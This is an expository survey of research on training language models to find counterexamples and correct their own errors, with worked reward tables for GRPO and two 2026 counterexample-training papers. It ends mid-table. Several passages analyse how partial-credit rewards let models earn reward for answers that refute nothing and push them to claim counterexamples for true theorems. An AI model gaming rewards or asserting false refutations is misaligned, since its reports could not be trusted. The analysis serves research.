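# Training reasoning models to refute false hypotheses and correct their own errors

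## What it means to refute a hypothesis and to correct an error

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Many of the claims in those steps are provisional, such as a conjecture about the problem, a guessed rule, a premise taken from the question, or a draft answer. Any such claim under test is a hypothesis, and to refute it is to show that it is false. Since the early 2020s, researchers have studied whether language models can refute their own false claims and whether training makes them better at it.

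In self-correction, a model changes its own wrong answer to a right one. The correction is intrinsic when nothing outside the model signals that the answer was wrong. In other settings, the signal comes from an external verifier, such as a program, another model, or a proof assistant (software that checks a formal proof line by line). Reflection is a looser term for any text in which a model re-examines its earlier reasoning, whether or not anything changes. A check is confirmatory when the model only restates its earlier result, even if it first writes "wait, let me check that". A corrective check finds an error and changes the result. A check can also raise a false alarm by reporting an error in correct work or offering a refutation of a true statement.

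### Contradiction and counterexample

We can prove by contradiction that if n² is even, then n is even. The proof starts by supposing the opposite, that some odd n has an even square. An odd number has the form 2k + 1, so its square is 4k² + 4k + 1, or 2(2k² + 2k) + 1, which is odd. The square would then be both even and odd, which is impossible, so the supposition is false and the original claim holds.

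A counterexample refutes a general claim by showing one case where it fails. For example, the hypothesis that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0 holds from n = 0 to n = 39, but at n = 40 the expression equals 1,681, which is 41 × 41. The number 40 is the witness, the specific object that refutes the claim.

A witness is easier to check than a proof by contradiction. A short program can substitute 40 and factor the result, regardless of how the model found the number. In a proof by contradiction, every line must be correct. A slip in the algebra can produce a contradiction from a true hypothesis, which is one way to get a false alarm. A contradiction also shows only that some assumption or step is wrong, not which one. However, witnesses can refute only claims of the form "for every". Refuting the claim that an odd perfect number exists, for example, requires a general argument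 because no single number can refute it.

Contradictory premises cause a separate problem, because in classical logic they entail every statement. Suppose a question states that every student in a class passed and that Maria, who is in the class, failed. The first premise implies that Maria passed, so the statement "Maria passed or the answer is 7" is true, since an "or" statement is true when either side is. But Maria did not pass, so the answer is 7. The same steps can prove any other number. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, and William of Soissons seems to have given the first proof in twelfth-century Paris. Paraconsistent logics reject this principle, but ordinary mathematics and most proof assistants keep it. A model that derives an answer from such premises may therefore have made no invalid step, but the useful response is to report that the premises conflict.

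### How training rewards a refutation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), or imitation, trains a model on example outputs. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that each token of an example becomes more probable given the tokens before it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as a per-token update that makes particular features of text more regular. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes SFT and reinforcement learning as one formula, in which SFT gives every token of every example the same coefficient, 1. If an example contains a wrong first attempt followed by a repair, SFT therefore makes both more probable, unless the trainers exclude the wrong attempt's tokens from training.

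Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own output. The model answers a question, an automatic check scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the method. It replaced the reward model, a second network that estimates how good an answer is, with a verification function, and subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. An outcome reward depends only on the finished result, while partial credit also rewards meeting some of the conditions for that result.

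Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) settles how much each output should count. The model samples several outputs for one question, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question and scored them with a trained reward model; *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out the version in which a verifier pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the task is to refute the claim about n² + n + 41, and the model samples four outputs:

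| Output | Result of the check | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness n = 40 | 1,681 = 41 × 41 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Witness n = 5 | 71 is prime | 0 | −0.58 |
| Witness n = 39 | 1,601 is prime | 0 | −0.58 |
| No witness; calls the claim true | Nothing to check | 0 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful output gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433. Lambert explains that a positive advantage makes an output's tokens more probable, a negative one makes them less probable, and zero changes nothing. If all four outputs had failed, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the question. This is a problem when refutations are hard to find, and it is the usual argument for partial credit.

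Every token in an output shares that output's advantage. If the first output above included a pointless paragraph of reflection before reaching 40, training would reinforce that paragraph too. *DeepSeekMath* also tried a variant that scores each reasoning step separately. This did better than scoring whole outputs in its experiments, but it requires a way to judge each step. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each output, so each token has less weight in a long output than in a short one. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token, and Lambert warns that biases of this kind can lead models to overthink.

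It is uncertain how much new ability this training adds. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning made the majority-vote answer among several samples correct more often, but did not raise the chance that at least one sample was correct. The paper interprets this as the model becoming more likely to give correct answers it could already produce. A model may likewise seem to learn self-correction when it has only become more likely to get the answer right the first time.

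### What a review does to accuracy

When a model reviews an answer, the score changes only if a wrong answer becomes right or a right answer becomes wrong. Otherwise, a right answer stays right or a wrong one stays wrong.

Let p be the accuracy of the first attempt, c the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and d the share of right answers that it spoils. Out of N questions the model starts with pN right answers and (1 − p)N wrong ones. The review gains c(1 − p)N answers and loses dpN. Dividing by N gives

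change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pd.

With c = 0.3 and d = 0.1, a model that starts at p = 0.6 has 40 wrong answers in every hundred. It repairs 12 of them and spoils 6 of its 60 right ones, for a gain of 6 points. At p = 0.9, the same review repairs 3 of 10 wrong answers and spoils 9 of 90 right ones, for a loss of 6 points. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) separated the ability to keep right answers from the ability to repair wrong ones, and *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) shows that c must be p/(1 − p) times as large as d for reviewing to break even. That ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. A model that is right 95% of the time therefore loses accuracy by reviewing if it spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers, even if it repairs every error.

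Measured counts show the same thing. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tracked all four outcomes for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Two of them happened to repair the same share of their errors, one on GSM8K (grade-school mathematics problems in words) and the other on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage):

| Model and task | First-attempt accuracy | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Change |
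|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 381 of 1,089 (35.0%) | 44 of 230 (19.1%) | +25.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 122 of 349 (35.0%) | 159 of 2,921 (5.4%) | −1.1 points |

The model that changed a far larger share of its right answers to wrong ones still had a much larger net gain, because it had so few right answers to lose. I would not read the 25-point gain as skill at finding errors, if only because 17.4% is a very low score on problems of this kind.

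Zhang also found that the way a script extracts answers can change the measured results, so part of the gain may come from giving the model a second chance to format its answer correctly.

The two rates also determine the accuracy that repeated review leads to. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats them as constant from round to round, so accuracy approaches a limit of c/(c + d). With c = 0.3 and d = 0.1, the limit is 75%. A model at 60% rises to 66% and then 69.6%, while a model at 90% falls to 84% and then 80.4%.

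Stronger models may also be worse at repairing the errors they make. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 solved 66% of 500 hard word problems and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model solved 94% and repaired 16.7%. The paper attributes this to strong models making fewer but deeper errors. But the DeepSeek model made only about 30 errors, so its repair rate is based on roughly five repairs.

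### Four tests of genuine correction

A model's accuracy can rise after a review in which it detected no errors, and a model can detect an error without being able to correct it. Four tests help distinguish these cases: selectivity, effect, use and transfer.

Selectivity means that the model responds to errors and leaves correct work alone. The repair rate alone cannot establish selectivity, because on yes-or-no questions a model that always switches its answer repairs every error (c = 1) but also spoils every right answer (d = 1). A model that never switches neither repairs nor spoils any answers. Zhang found that OLMo-3-7B came close to this on GSM8K, with 533 right answers before review and the same 533 after it, because the procedure kept the first answer almost every time. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tests selectivity directly by comparing how often a model revises wrong answers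 with how often it revises right ones, and finds that the ability to detect errors depends on the task.

A review is effective if it improves answers compared with a baseline that uses the same number of model calls. The baseline matters because a review requires extra calls, and using them to generate several independent answers and take a majority vote might have helped more.

A model is using a check if removing the check changes the result. Experimenters have to test this separately from whether the model corrects its errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a Claude model flagged only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them, so many of the corrections must have come from answering again without identifying an error. Besides removing a check, experimenters can plant a known error in the reasoning and see whether the model repairs it.

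There is little reason to assume that correction will transfer, meaning that it will work on kinds of error absent from the training data. Reitich stresses that c and d describe a particular model, instruction and set of tasks, and are not fixed traits of the model. In one of his experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. It broke 100 when the prompt also contained material from a second model, with everything else unchanged.

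### What models could do when asked to review their work

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first widely cited paper to report that models fail to correct their own reasoning. In its experiments, a model answered a question, reviewed its answer and wrote feedback, then used the feedback to answer again. On 200 GSM8K problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where the wrong options often look relevant and asking the model to reconsider pushes it towards one of them. Other wordings of the review prompt reduced the losses in some cases but did not raise accuracy above that of the first answers.

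Huang and colleagues traced some of the improvements reported in earlier papers to the use of the answer key. The procedure stopped revising as soon as an answer was correct, so the model could not spoil a right answer, and d in the formula was zero. GPT-4 rose to 97.5% under this procedure. Reitich later calculated from the published totals that GPT-4, which began with 191 right answers and 9 wrong ones, must have made exactly four repairs with the key. In the first round without the key, it spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers and repaired anywhere from none to all nine of its errors. The experiment is strong evidence that review made GPT-4 less accurate on these problems, but it provides almost no evidence about how well the model could repair a mistake.

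Huang and colleagues also compared debate with majority voting, using the same number of responses for each. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debating one another reached 83.0% on GSM8K with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. On a writing task with fixed requirements, an earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. Huang and colleagues found that a clearer first prompt scored 81.8% without self-correction, and that adding self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%.

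By 2026 the results had become less uniform. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) compared first and revised answers task by task and found the clearest gains on Boolean satisfiability, where the goal is to find true-or-false values that make every clause of a formula true. Finding these values is hard, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the clauses. Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's from 60.7% to 82.9%, and Mistral Large's from 34.6% to 65.0%.

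The published shares of the four outcomes are enough to calculate c and d. On the satisfiability puzzles, Claude Haiku repaired about 74% of its wrong answers and spoiled none of its right ones. On the multiple-choice part of BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the same model repaired about 20% of its wrong answers and spoiled 38% of its right ones. On 200 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, it repaired 22 of 178 wrong answers and spoiled 17 of 22 right ones. Its accuracy there still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, but the pattern looks much more like guessing again than finding mistakes. In the word game Codenames, the model replaced its first clue 98.7% of the time, and its score dropped.

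Stav and colleagues then asked two other models to rate 23 subtasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Average gains were larger on subtasks whose answers were rated easier to verify (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on those rated as needing more reasoning (0.54). Scores rose by 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles but fell by 4.3 on film recommendations. The ratings are only model judgements, and the correlations were significant for about half of the individual models.

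There are two reasons to be cautious about the gains. First, Stav and colleagues did not compare review with a majority vote using equal compute, the comparison that overturned the debate result in 2023. Second, although their second prompt for the satisfiability puzzles added no facts about the problem, it told the model to check each clause one by one, which the first prompt did not. With that instruction, the model might have achieved some of the improvement on its first attempt. Still, the model repaired three quarters of its errors and spoiled no correct answers, which Huang and colleagues did not find. Such a result is plausible on a task with a quick, explicit check.

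Zhang's wider survey fits this reading and includes more failures. Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

All these experiments ask a trained model to review its work without changing its weights. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a 2024 survey, concluded that self-correction can work where reliable external feedback is available, and that large-scale fine-tuning can also enable it. SCoRe uses fine-tuning, and rewards a model for a better second attempt.

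## Learning to Disprove: counterexamples checked by a proof assistant

A model can practise refuting others' claims before it has to refute its own. In *Learning to Disprove*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of models to find counterexamples to mathematical statements and to prove in Lean 4, a proof assistant, that the counterexamples work. Because Lean checks the proofs, the models get no credit for text that only sounds like a refutation.

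### Earlier tests of counterexample finding

Two benchmarks from 2025 had already measured how well models find counterexamples. *One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang et al., 2025) introduced CounterMath, a set of 1,216 university-level statements from Chinese textbooks on counterexamples in algebra, topology and analysis. A model has to label each statement true or false and give reasons. Because most statements are true, the benchmark uses macro F1, which gives the true and false classes equal weight and so penalises a model that always answers "true". OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, at 60.1 out of 100, and many open-weight models scored around 30.

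A model can reach the correct verdict without finding a counterexample, so GPT-4o compared the examples in each answer with the textbook's. It judged 39.8% of o1-preview's examples fully consistent with the reference. In a sample of 100 cases, GPT-4o's comparisons were 93.5% accurate against human judgement, but it could still mark a valid counterexample as a mismatch if it was of a different kind from the textbook's. The same team then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,025 proofs that use examples. Its F1 score rose only from 38.3 to 39.7, while its score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 80.5 to 87.9. Training on these proofs seems to have helped with ordinary problems more than with counterexamples.

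*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel et al., 2025) checks counterexamples by running code. Its benchmark, REFUTE, contains 324 incorrect solutions to programming problems, and a counterexample is an input on which the solution fails. The strongest models refuted fewer than 9% of the incorrect solutions, although they could solve about 48% of the problems themselves. Current models may do much better, but the gap matters for self-correction because a model that cannot find an input on which its code fails has little information to guide a repair.

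### Making false conjectures by dropping a hypothesis

Training requires many more examples than these benchmarks contain. Li and colleagues note that most data for neural provers, which are models that write formal proofs, consists of statements to prove. They therefore made their own conjectures out of theorems that already had proofs. Such a theorem has the form

for every x, if H1(x) and H2(x), then C(x),

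where H1 is one hypothesis, H2 stands for all the others, and C is the conclusion. Deleting H1 leaves a stronger claim: for every x, if H2(x), then C(x). A counterexample to the stronger claim is an x for which H2(x) is true and C(x) is false.

Every even number above 2 is composite, meaning it is a product of two smaller whole numbers. Removing the word "even" from this theorem makes it false, with 3 as a counterexample.

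Dropping a hypothesis from a theorem sometimes leaves a true claim, because the theorem may not have needed that hypothesis. For example, "if n is even and above 2, then n² + n is even" stays true without "even", since n² + n equals n(n + 1) and one of two consecutive integers is always even. A proof that uses a hypothesis does not show that the theorem needs it, because another proof might do without it.

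The losses from this can be large. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) dropped hypotheses from 6,748 undergraduate theorems to obtain 18,262 candidates. They kept the 4,707 for which another model confirmed that the candidate was well posed, wrote a program to check counterexamples, and found one that passed. A false conjecture could fail this filter because the model wrote a bad program, so we cannot tell from the yield how many of the rejected candidates were true.

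Li and colleagues implemented the deletion as a Lean command and applied it to theorems from four sources, including Mathlib (Lean's community mathematics library) and intermediate steps from machine-written proofs. This produced about 575,000 candidates. Generating each candidate takes very little computation, but performance stopped improving after training on about half of the data, and the team concluded that much of the data was redundant.

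### Proposing a witness and proving that it works

Qwen3 8B reads the formal statement and proposes a witness in ordinary language. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B then receives the statement and the witness and writes a Lean proof. In the example above, the statement to prove is that some number above 2 is not composite. The proof supplies a number, such as 3, and shows that it meets both conditions.

Li and colleagues trained the two models by expert iteration, in which models learn from their own successful attempts. In each round, the models attempted a new batch of 10,000 problems, Lean checked the proofs, and the team fine-tuned both models on the attempts, weighted by reward. After 56 rounds, which covered each problem once, the team trained the models again on the answers that Lean had verified. The scoring works as in RLVR, but the update resembles weighted imitation. The team also adapted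 a variant of GRPO to keep proofs from becoming too short or too long.

The team gave partial credit for a second, often easier proof that the witness violates the dropped hypothesis, so that the models could also learn from problems they failed to solve.

### Why the witness must violate the dropped hypothesis

Suppose that a is a valid witness, so H2(a) is true and C(a) is false. If H1(a) were also true, C(a) would be true by the original theorem, so H1(a) must be false. Every valid witness therefore violates H1, although violating H1 is not enough to make a witness valid.

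The reward is

r = α × (main proof) + (1 − α) × (auxiliary proof),

where each term in brackets is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. The main proof shows that the witness refutes the new claim, and the auxiliary proof shows that H1 fails. Li and colleagues set α to 0.8. For the claim that every whole number above 2 is composite, the rewards are as follows, assuming that the prover finds every proof that exists:

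| Witness | Refutes the claim? | Violates "even"? | Reward at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes, 3 is prime | Yes | 1.0 |
| 9 | No, 9 = 3 × 3 | Yes | 0.2 |
| 4 | No, 4 = 2 × 2 | No | 0 |

With an outcome reward (α = 1), 9 and 4 would both receive zero. The auxiliary part gives 9 a higher reward than 4 because 9 has the property that every counterexample needs. It also rewards the right witness when the prover completes the auxiliary proof but not the main one.

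One problem in the paper concerns a sequence of integers in which every term from the fifth on equals xₙ₋₁ − xₙ₋₂ + xₙ₋₃ − xₙ₋₄. The theorem fixes x₁₀ = −267, x₁₁ = 211 and x₁₂ = 375, so x₁₄ = x₁₃ + 103. It states that if x₁₃ is not 420, then x₁₄ is not 523. Without the hypothesis about x₁₃, a counterexample needs x₁₄ = 523, which forces x₁₃ = 420, the one value that the hypothesis excluded. The sequence that starts 211, 375, 420, 523 is such a counterexample.

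### The target error in the March version

The March 2026 version of the paper incorrectly posed this problem as finding a sequence in which x₁₄ is *not* 523, which kept the theorem's conclusion instead of negating it. A revision in October corrected the general target to an x that satisfies H2 and violates C, and credited Terry Ding with spotting the error.

The two targets reward different witnesses. In the table above, the uncorrected target would require a composite number above 2. The number 9 would receive a reward of 1.0 and 4 would receive 0.8, while 3, the only real counterexample of the three, would receive 0.2. In the sequence problem, no answer could earn both parts of the reward, because any sequence in which x₁₄ is not 523 also satisfies the dropped hypothesis.

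For at least that one problem, the error was in the experiment as well as the write-up. The appendix reproduces the prompt with the wrong target and the models' answers to it, including a sequence that Li and colleagues first presented as a correct counterexample. The October version gives the same results as the March version, and the team does not report rebuilding the data or repeating the experiments. If the error occurred throughout the training set, the models practised finding examples that agree with the theorem. Zouak and colleagues had similarly criticised the paper's formulation for allowing a witness that satisfies all the remaining hypotheses but leaves the conclusion true.

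Lean cannot catch this kind of error because it only checks whether a proof establishes the statement it was given. Finding the error requires a comparison with the original conjecture. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), a study of research-level conjectures, instructs its reviewing model to make this comparison by checking every hypothesis and testing the witness against the exact negation of the conjecture.

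### Results on three benchmarks

Li and colleagues evaluated the trained pair on three sets of problems. For-Counter contains 1,058 problems that another model translated into Lean from CounterMath. Veri-Formalize contains 3,000 supposedly unprovable Lean translations of mathematics problems, where a counterexample would expose a faulty translation. Veri-Reason contains 3,000 reasoning steps from attempted proofs, where a counterexample would expose a false step.

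The baselines were five open neural provers and four general-purpose models. The table compares the trained pair with whichever baseline did best in each case. For the trained pair, nine attempts means three witnesses with three attempted proofs each. A problem counts as solved if any attempt succeeds.

| Benchmark | Best baseline, one attempt | Trained pair, one attempt | Best baseline, nine attempts | Trained pair, nine attempts |
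|---|---|---|---|---|
| For-Counter (1,058) | 127 | 222 | 224 | 302 |
| Veri-Reason (3,000) | 144 | 213 | 234 | 295 |
| Veri-Formalize (3,000) | 111 | 174 | 249 | 313 |

With one attempt, the relative gains are 74%, 47% and 56%. The absolute solve rates are modest, at 21% on For-Counter and only 6 to 7% on the other two sets. Li and colleagues reported counts because the benchmarks contain inaccuracies, so the number of solvable problems is unknown. Most CounterMath statements are true, which suggests that many of the Lean problems in For-Counter ask for an object with unusual properties and do not involve a false claim.

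Four of the five neural provers solved between 89 and 127 of the For-Counter problems in one attempt, while the general-purpose models solved between 19 and 61. The general-purpose models dated from 2025, three were small versions, and some of their failures may have come from trouble writing Lean. All the baselines were language models, so the comparison does not show how many problems an ordinary search would solve. *Lean Disprove*, a tool presented at ICML 2026, gives coding agents a command that looks for a counterexample with methods such as finite enumeration and random sampling, then builds a proof from the witness it finds.

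A fairer measure of the training is the same pair of models before and after it. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations:

| Models | Validation set, one attempt | For-Counter, one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Neither trained | 26.2% | 14.1% |
| Only the proposer trained | 30.9% | 15.2% |
| Only the prover trained | 47.2% | 19.1% |
| Both trained | 49.8% | 20.9% |

By this measure, the relative gain on For-Counter is about 48%, since part of the 74% came from adding a proposer to the prover. Most of the improvement came from training the prover, and the team called the proposer's contribution relatively marginal. The models may therefore have learned more about writing this kind of Lean proof than about finding counterexamples. That would also explain how training could help on For-Counter even with a faulty target, because both targets require a proof that some object exists.

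The gain persisted with more attempts. The share of For-Counter problems solved within nine attempts rose from 21.0% to 28.5%. *DeepSeekMath* found no such increase from its reinforcement learning.

### What the auxiliary reward added

To test the auxiliary reward, Li and colleagues repeated the training with α set to 1.0, so that only the main proof counted. They compared the two versions on 3,000 validation problems that they had kept out of training:

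| Attempts | Main proof only (α = 1.0) | Both proofs (α = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 49% |
| 4 | 46% | 52% |
| 9 | 47% | 54% |

With one attempt, the difference is six points, or about 180 of the 3,000 problems. Training with both rewards also converged faster. The six-point difference is too large to come from the choice of test problems, though it could partly reflect variation between training runs. A more serious concern is that the validation problems came from the same hypothesis-dropping process as the training data and include the wrongly posed sequence problem. The comparison therefore needs repeating with the corrected target.

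Partial credit could also direct training towards easy proofs. It is easy to prove that 9 is odd, and at α = 0.8 a model that proposed only odd composite numbers would receive 0.2 every time without refuting anything. Five such attempts carry as much weight as one complete refutation. If every failed refutation still received credit for the auxiliary part, partial successes would make up more than half of the total weight whenever fewer than one attempt in six fully succeeded.

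Even before training, the models were above that level on the validation set, at 26.2%, which may be why the auxiliary reward did no visible harm. Crowding out is more likely on hard conjectures, where an outcome reward also gives the models least to learn from. Li and colleagues tried only two values of α, so their results do not show what balance is best. A lower weight for the auxiliary proof, or one that shrinks as the models improve, might work better.

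### When the prover ignores the proposed witness

The main proof establishes that a witness exists, but it need not use the one the other model proposed. If the proposer suggests 9 and the prover writes a proof with 3 instead, Lean accepts the proof and the proposer gets credit for a number that refutes nothing. The proposer can also miss out on credit for correctly suggesting 3 if the prover replaces it with a number that fails.

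In one such case in the appendix, the prover received a description of a sequence and wrote a different one, with chosen values at positions 10 to 13 and zeros everywhere else. That sequence breaks the recurrence at n = 10, so the proof failed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the prover often does not use the witness it receives, which makes the feedback to the proposer inaccurate. This may be one reason the proposer improved so little. It also makes the comparison of the four combinations harder to interpret, because a trained prover may have become better at choosing its own witnesses.

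The team could fix this by putting the proposed witness into the statement. Lean would then require a proof that 9 is greater than 2 and not composite, and no such proof exists. But the proposer writes in ordinary language, so something would have to translate its answer into Lean without changing its meaning. This is trivial for a number but can be hard for a function or an infinite sequence.

The proposer also made more basic errors. In another answer to the sequence problem, it gave a formula with complex values, although the problem asked for integers. The team attributes such failures to the models' small size and suggests using larger models or tools for calculation.

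### From refuting conjectures to checking reasoning

Veri-Reason is the benchmark closest to self-correction. Its steps come from DSP+, a system that drafts an informal proof, turns the draft into a formal outline, and tries to prove each step. If a step is false, the system can spend all its effort trying to prove it. A counterexample would identify the false step and show that the outline needs revision.

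The trained pair refuted 213 of the 3,000 steps in one attempt and 295 in nine attempts. When it finds no counterexample, the step may be true or the search may have failed. Li and colleagues counted refutations but did not test whether DSP+ wrote better proofs when told that a step was false, so the experiment covers error detection but not correction. Because Lean checks the refutations, a system that used them would be correcting itself with external feedback, not intrinsically.

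The team never tested the trained models on true statements. Every problem in the validation set and the three benchmarks calls for a counterexample, and the prompt instructs the proposer to find one, with no option to answer that none exists. Lean cannot certify a counterexample to a true statement, because no valid proof of one exists. But the proposer might still confidently offer one, and a user who did not run Lean would have no warning. The risk is real, since Zouak and colleagues found that training their model with partial credit let it refute as many false theorems as training with an outcome reward, but left it worse at recognising true ones.

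## SymCE: imitation and reinforcement compared on false theorems

Zouak and colleagues also found that training on counterexamples can lead a model to offer them even for true theorems. Their training environment, SymCE, consists of their 4,707 false conjectures and the Python programs that check proposed counterexamples. They used it to train Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters, first by imitation and then by GRPO with one of two rewards.

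### How the program checks a witness

The conjectures come from undergraduate theorems in algebra, number theory and real analysis, each with one hypothesis dropped. The model answers with a Python expression for the witness, such as an integer in number theory or a matrix in linear algebra. The prompt includes a one-sentence description of the expected form.

The program returns one truth value for each remaining hypothesis and one for the negated conclusion. A witness is valid only if all of these values are true. For the false claim that every whole number above 2 is composite, it would return these values:

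| Witness | Above 2? | Not composite? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | True | True | Valid counterexample |
| 9 | True | False | Meets the hypothesis but refutes nothing |
| 2 | False | True | Negates the conclusion but breaks the hypothesis |

The median check takes 132 milliseconds and tests exactly the object the model wrote. This avoids a problem in the Lean experiment, where the prover could substitute its own witness. However, the check covers a narrower range of mathematics, because Python must be able to decide every condition.

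The model can also answer NONE, meaning that no counterexample exists. All the training conjectures were supposed to be false, so NONE was always the wrong answer during training.

The imitation stage used only counterexamples as example answers and took less than five minutes on one graphics card. GRPO then trained the resulting model for about nine hours, making four passes through 3,506 conjectures and sampling four outputs for each.

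### The same four answers under two rewards

The reward is

r = α × (h/k) + β × q + γ × p − δ × a − ε × e,

where h is the number of remaining hypotheses that the witness meets, out of k. The other four symbols are each 1 or 0. Their meanings and the two sets of weights are as follows:

| Part of the reward | Dense weight | Sparse weight |
|---|---|---|
| Share of remaining hypotheses met (α) | 0.25 | 0 |
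| Conclusion negated, q = 1 (β) | 0.65 | 1 |
| Answer in readable form, p = 1 (γ) | 0.10 | 0 |
| Penalty for NONE, a = 1 (δ) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Penalty for an unparseable answer, e = 1 (ε) | 1.00 | 1 |

The dense reward gives partial credit. The sparse reward is a pure outcome reward, except that it also penalises answers the program cannot parse. NONE counts as parseable, so its dense reward is 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20.

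Suppose that GRPO samples four answers to the claim about composite numbers. Their rewards and advantages are as follows:

| Answer | Dense reward | Dense advantage | Sparse reward | Sparse advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 | +1.31 | 1 | +1.41 |
| 9 | 0.35 | +0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| NONE | −0.20 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Unparseable text | −1.00 | −1.41 | −1 | −1.41 |

The dense rewards average 0.0375 with a standard deviation of 0.734, and the sparse rewards average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.707. Both make the valid witness more likely and the unparseable text less likely. Only the dense rewards distinguish the other two answers, making the failed refutation more likely and NONE less likely.

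The dense and sparse rewards differ more on a hard conjecture that the model fails to refute. If two answers are failed refutations like 9 and two are NONE, the dense reward gives each failed refutation an advantage of +1 and each NONE an advantage of −1. The sparse reward gives all four answers an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from that group.

Preferring an attempt to NONE is reasonable when every conjecture has a counterexample, but it becomes a problem later, when the model is given a true theorem and NONE is the right answer. Zouak and colleagues also set the weights so that satisfying the hypotheses could never earn a higher reward than negating the conclusion. A witness that negates the conclusion receives at least 0.75, compared with at most 0.35 for one that does not.

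The published formula also rewards some answers that refute nothing. The number 2 negates the conclusion because it is not composite, but it violates the remaining hypothesis. It still earns 0.75 under the dense weights and the full 1 under the sparse weights. After reinforcement learning, 61% of the model's answers to the test conjectures negated the conclusion, and 11% of all answers did so with a witness that violated a hypothesis. A reward that required every truth value to be true would have removed the incentive for these answers.

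### Results on false conjectures

The test set contains 201 false conjectures. Zouak and colleagues trained each version four times with different random seeds and used one seed as the reference for their detailed analysis.

| False conjectures refuted | Before training | After SFT | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, reference seed | 30% | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| One attempt, mean of four seeds | 30% | 34% | 49% | 46% |
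| At least one success in eight, mean of four seeds | 49% | 62% | 66% | 64% |

Imitation did teach the model the answer format. Before training, 55% of its outputs lacked the tag that marks a final answer. Those outputs could not count as successes, so the model must have succeeded on about two thirds of the conjectures it answered in the required form, though some of those were probably the easier ones. After SFT, missing tags were no longer the main problem. The model had learned to write things that look like counterexamples much better than it had learned to find them, and the share of witnesses that met the hypotheses without refuting the conjecture rose from 1% to 31%.

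Imitation may have helped so little partly because a false claim often has many counterexamples. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, point out that SFT reinforces only the solution in the training example and penalises other correct ones. If the example refutes the composite-number claim with 3, imitation makes 5 and 7 less probable, although both are also valid counterexamples that a verifier would accept.

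Compared with SFT, reinforcement learning raised success on one attempt by 12 to 15 points but success within eight attempts by only 2 to 4. This suggests that after imitation the model could already refute, within eight attempts, most of the conjectures that the final model could, and that reinforcement learning made it succeed on them more reliably. *DeepSeekMath* reported much the same pattern on ordinary problems.

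The trained model also did well against other systems. The best of five mathematics models with 7 billion parameters refuted 30% of the test conjectures, and six commercial models from Google and DeepSeek refuted between 42% and 58%. I would be careful with that comparison, partly because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 58% and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had written the verifiers, scored 43%, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability alone. The trained models had also practised writing witnesses in the Python form the verifiers accept, while the others had only the description in the prompt.

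### What happened to true theorems

Zouak and colleagues also gave the models 347 true theorems, using two prompts. With the training prompt, which asks for a counterexample, the correct answer was NONE. The other prompt asked whether the theorem was true or false.

| True theorems recognised | Before training | After SFT | Dense reward | Sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt, reference seed | 27% | 0% | 34% | 65% |
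| Training prompt, mean of four seeds | 27% | 0% | 33% | 66% |
| Explicit question, reference seed | 36% | 21% | 73% | 84% |
| Explicit question, mean of four seeds | 36% | 16% | 71% | 75% |

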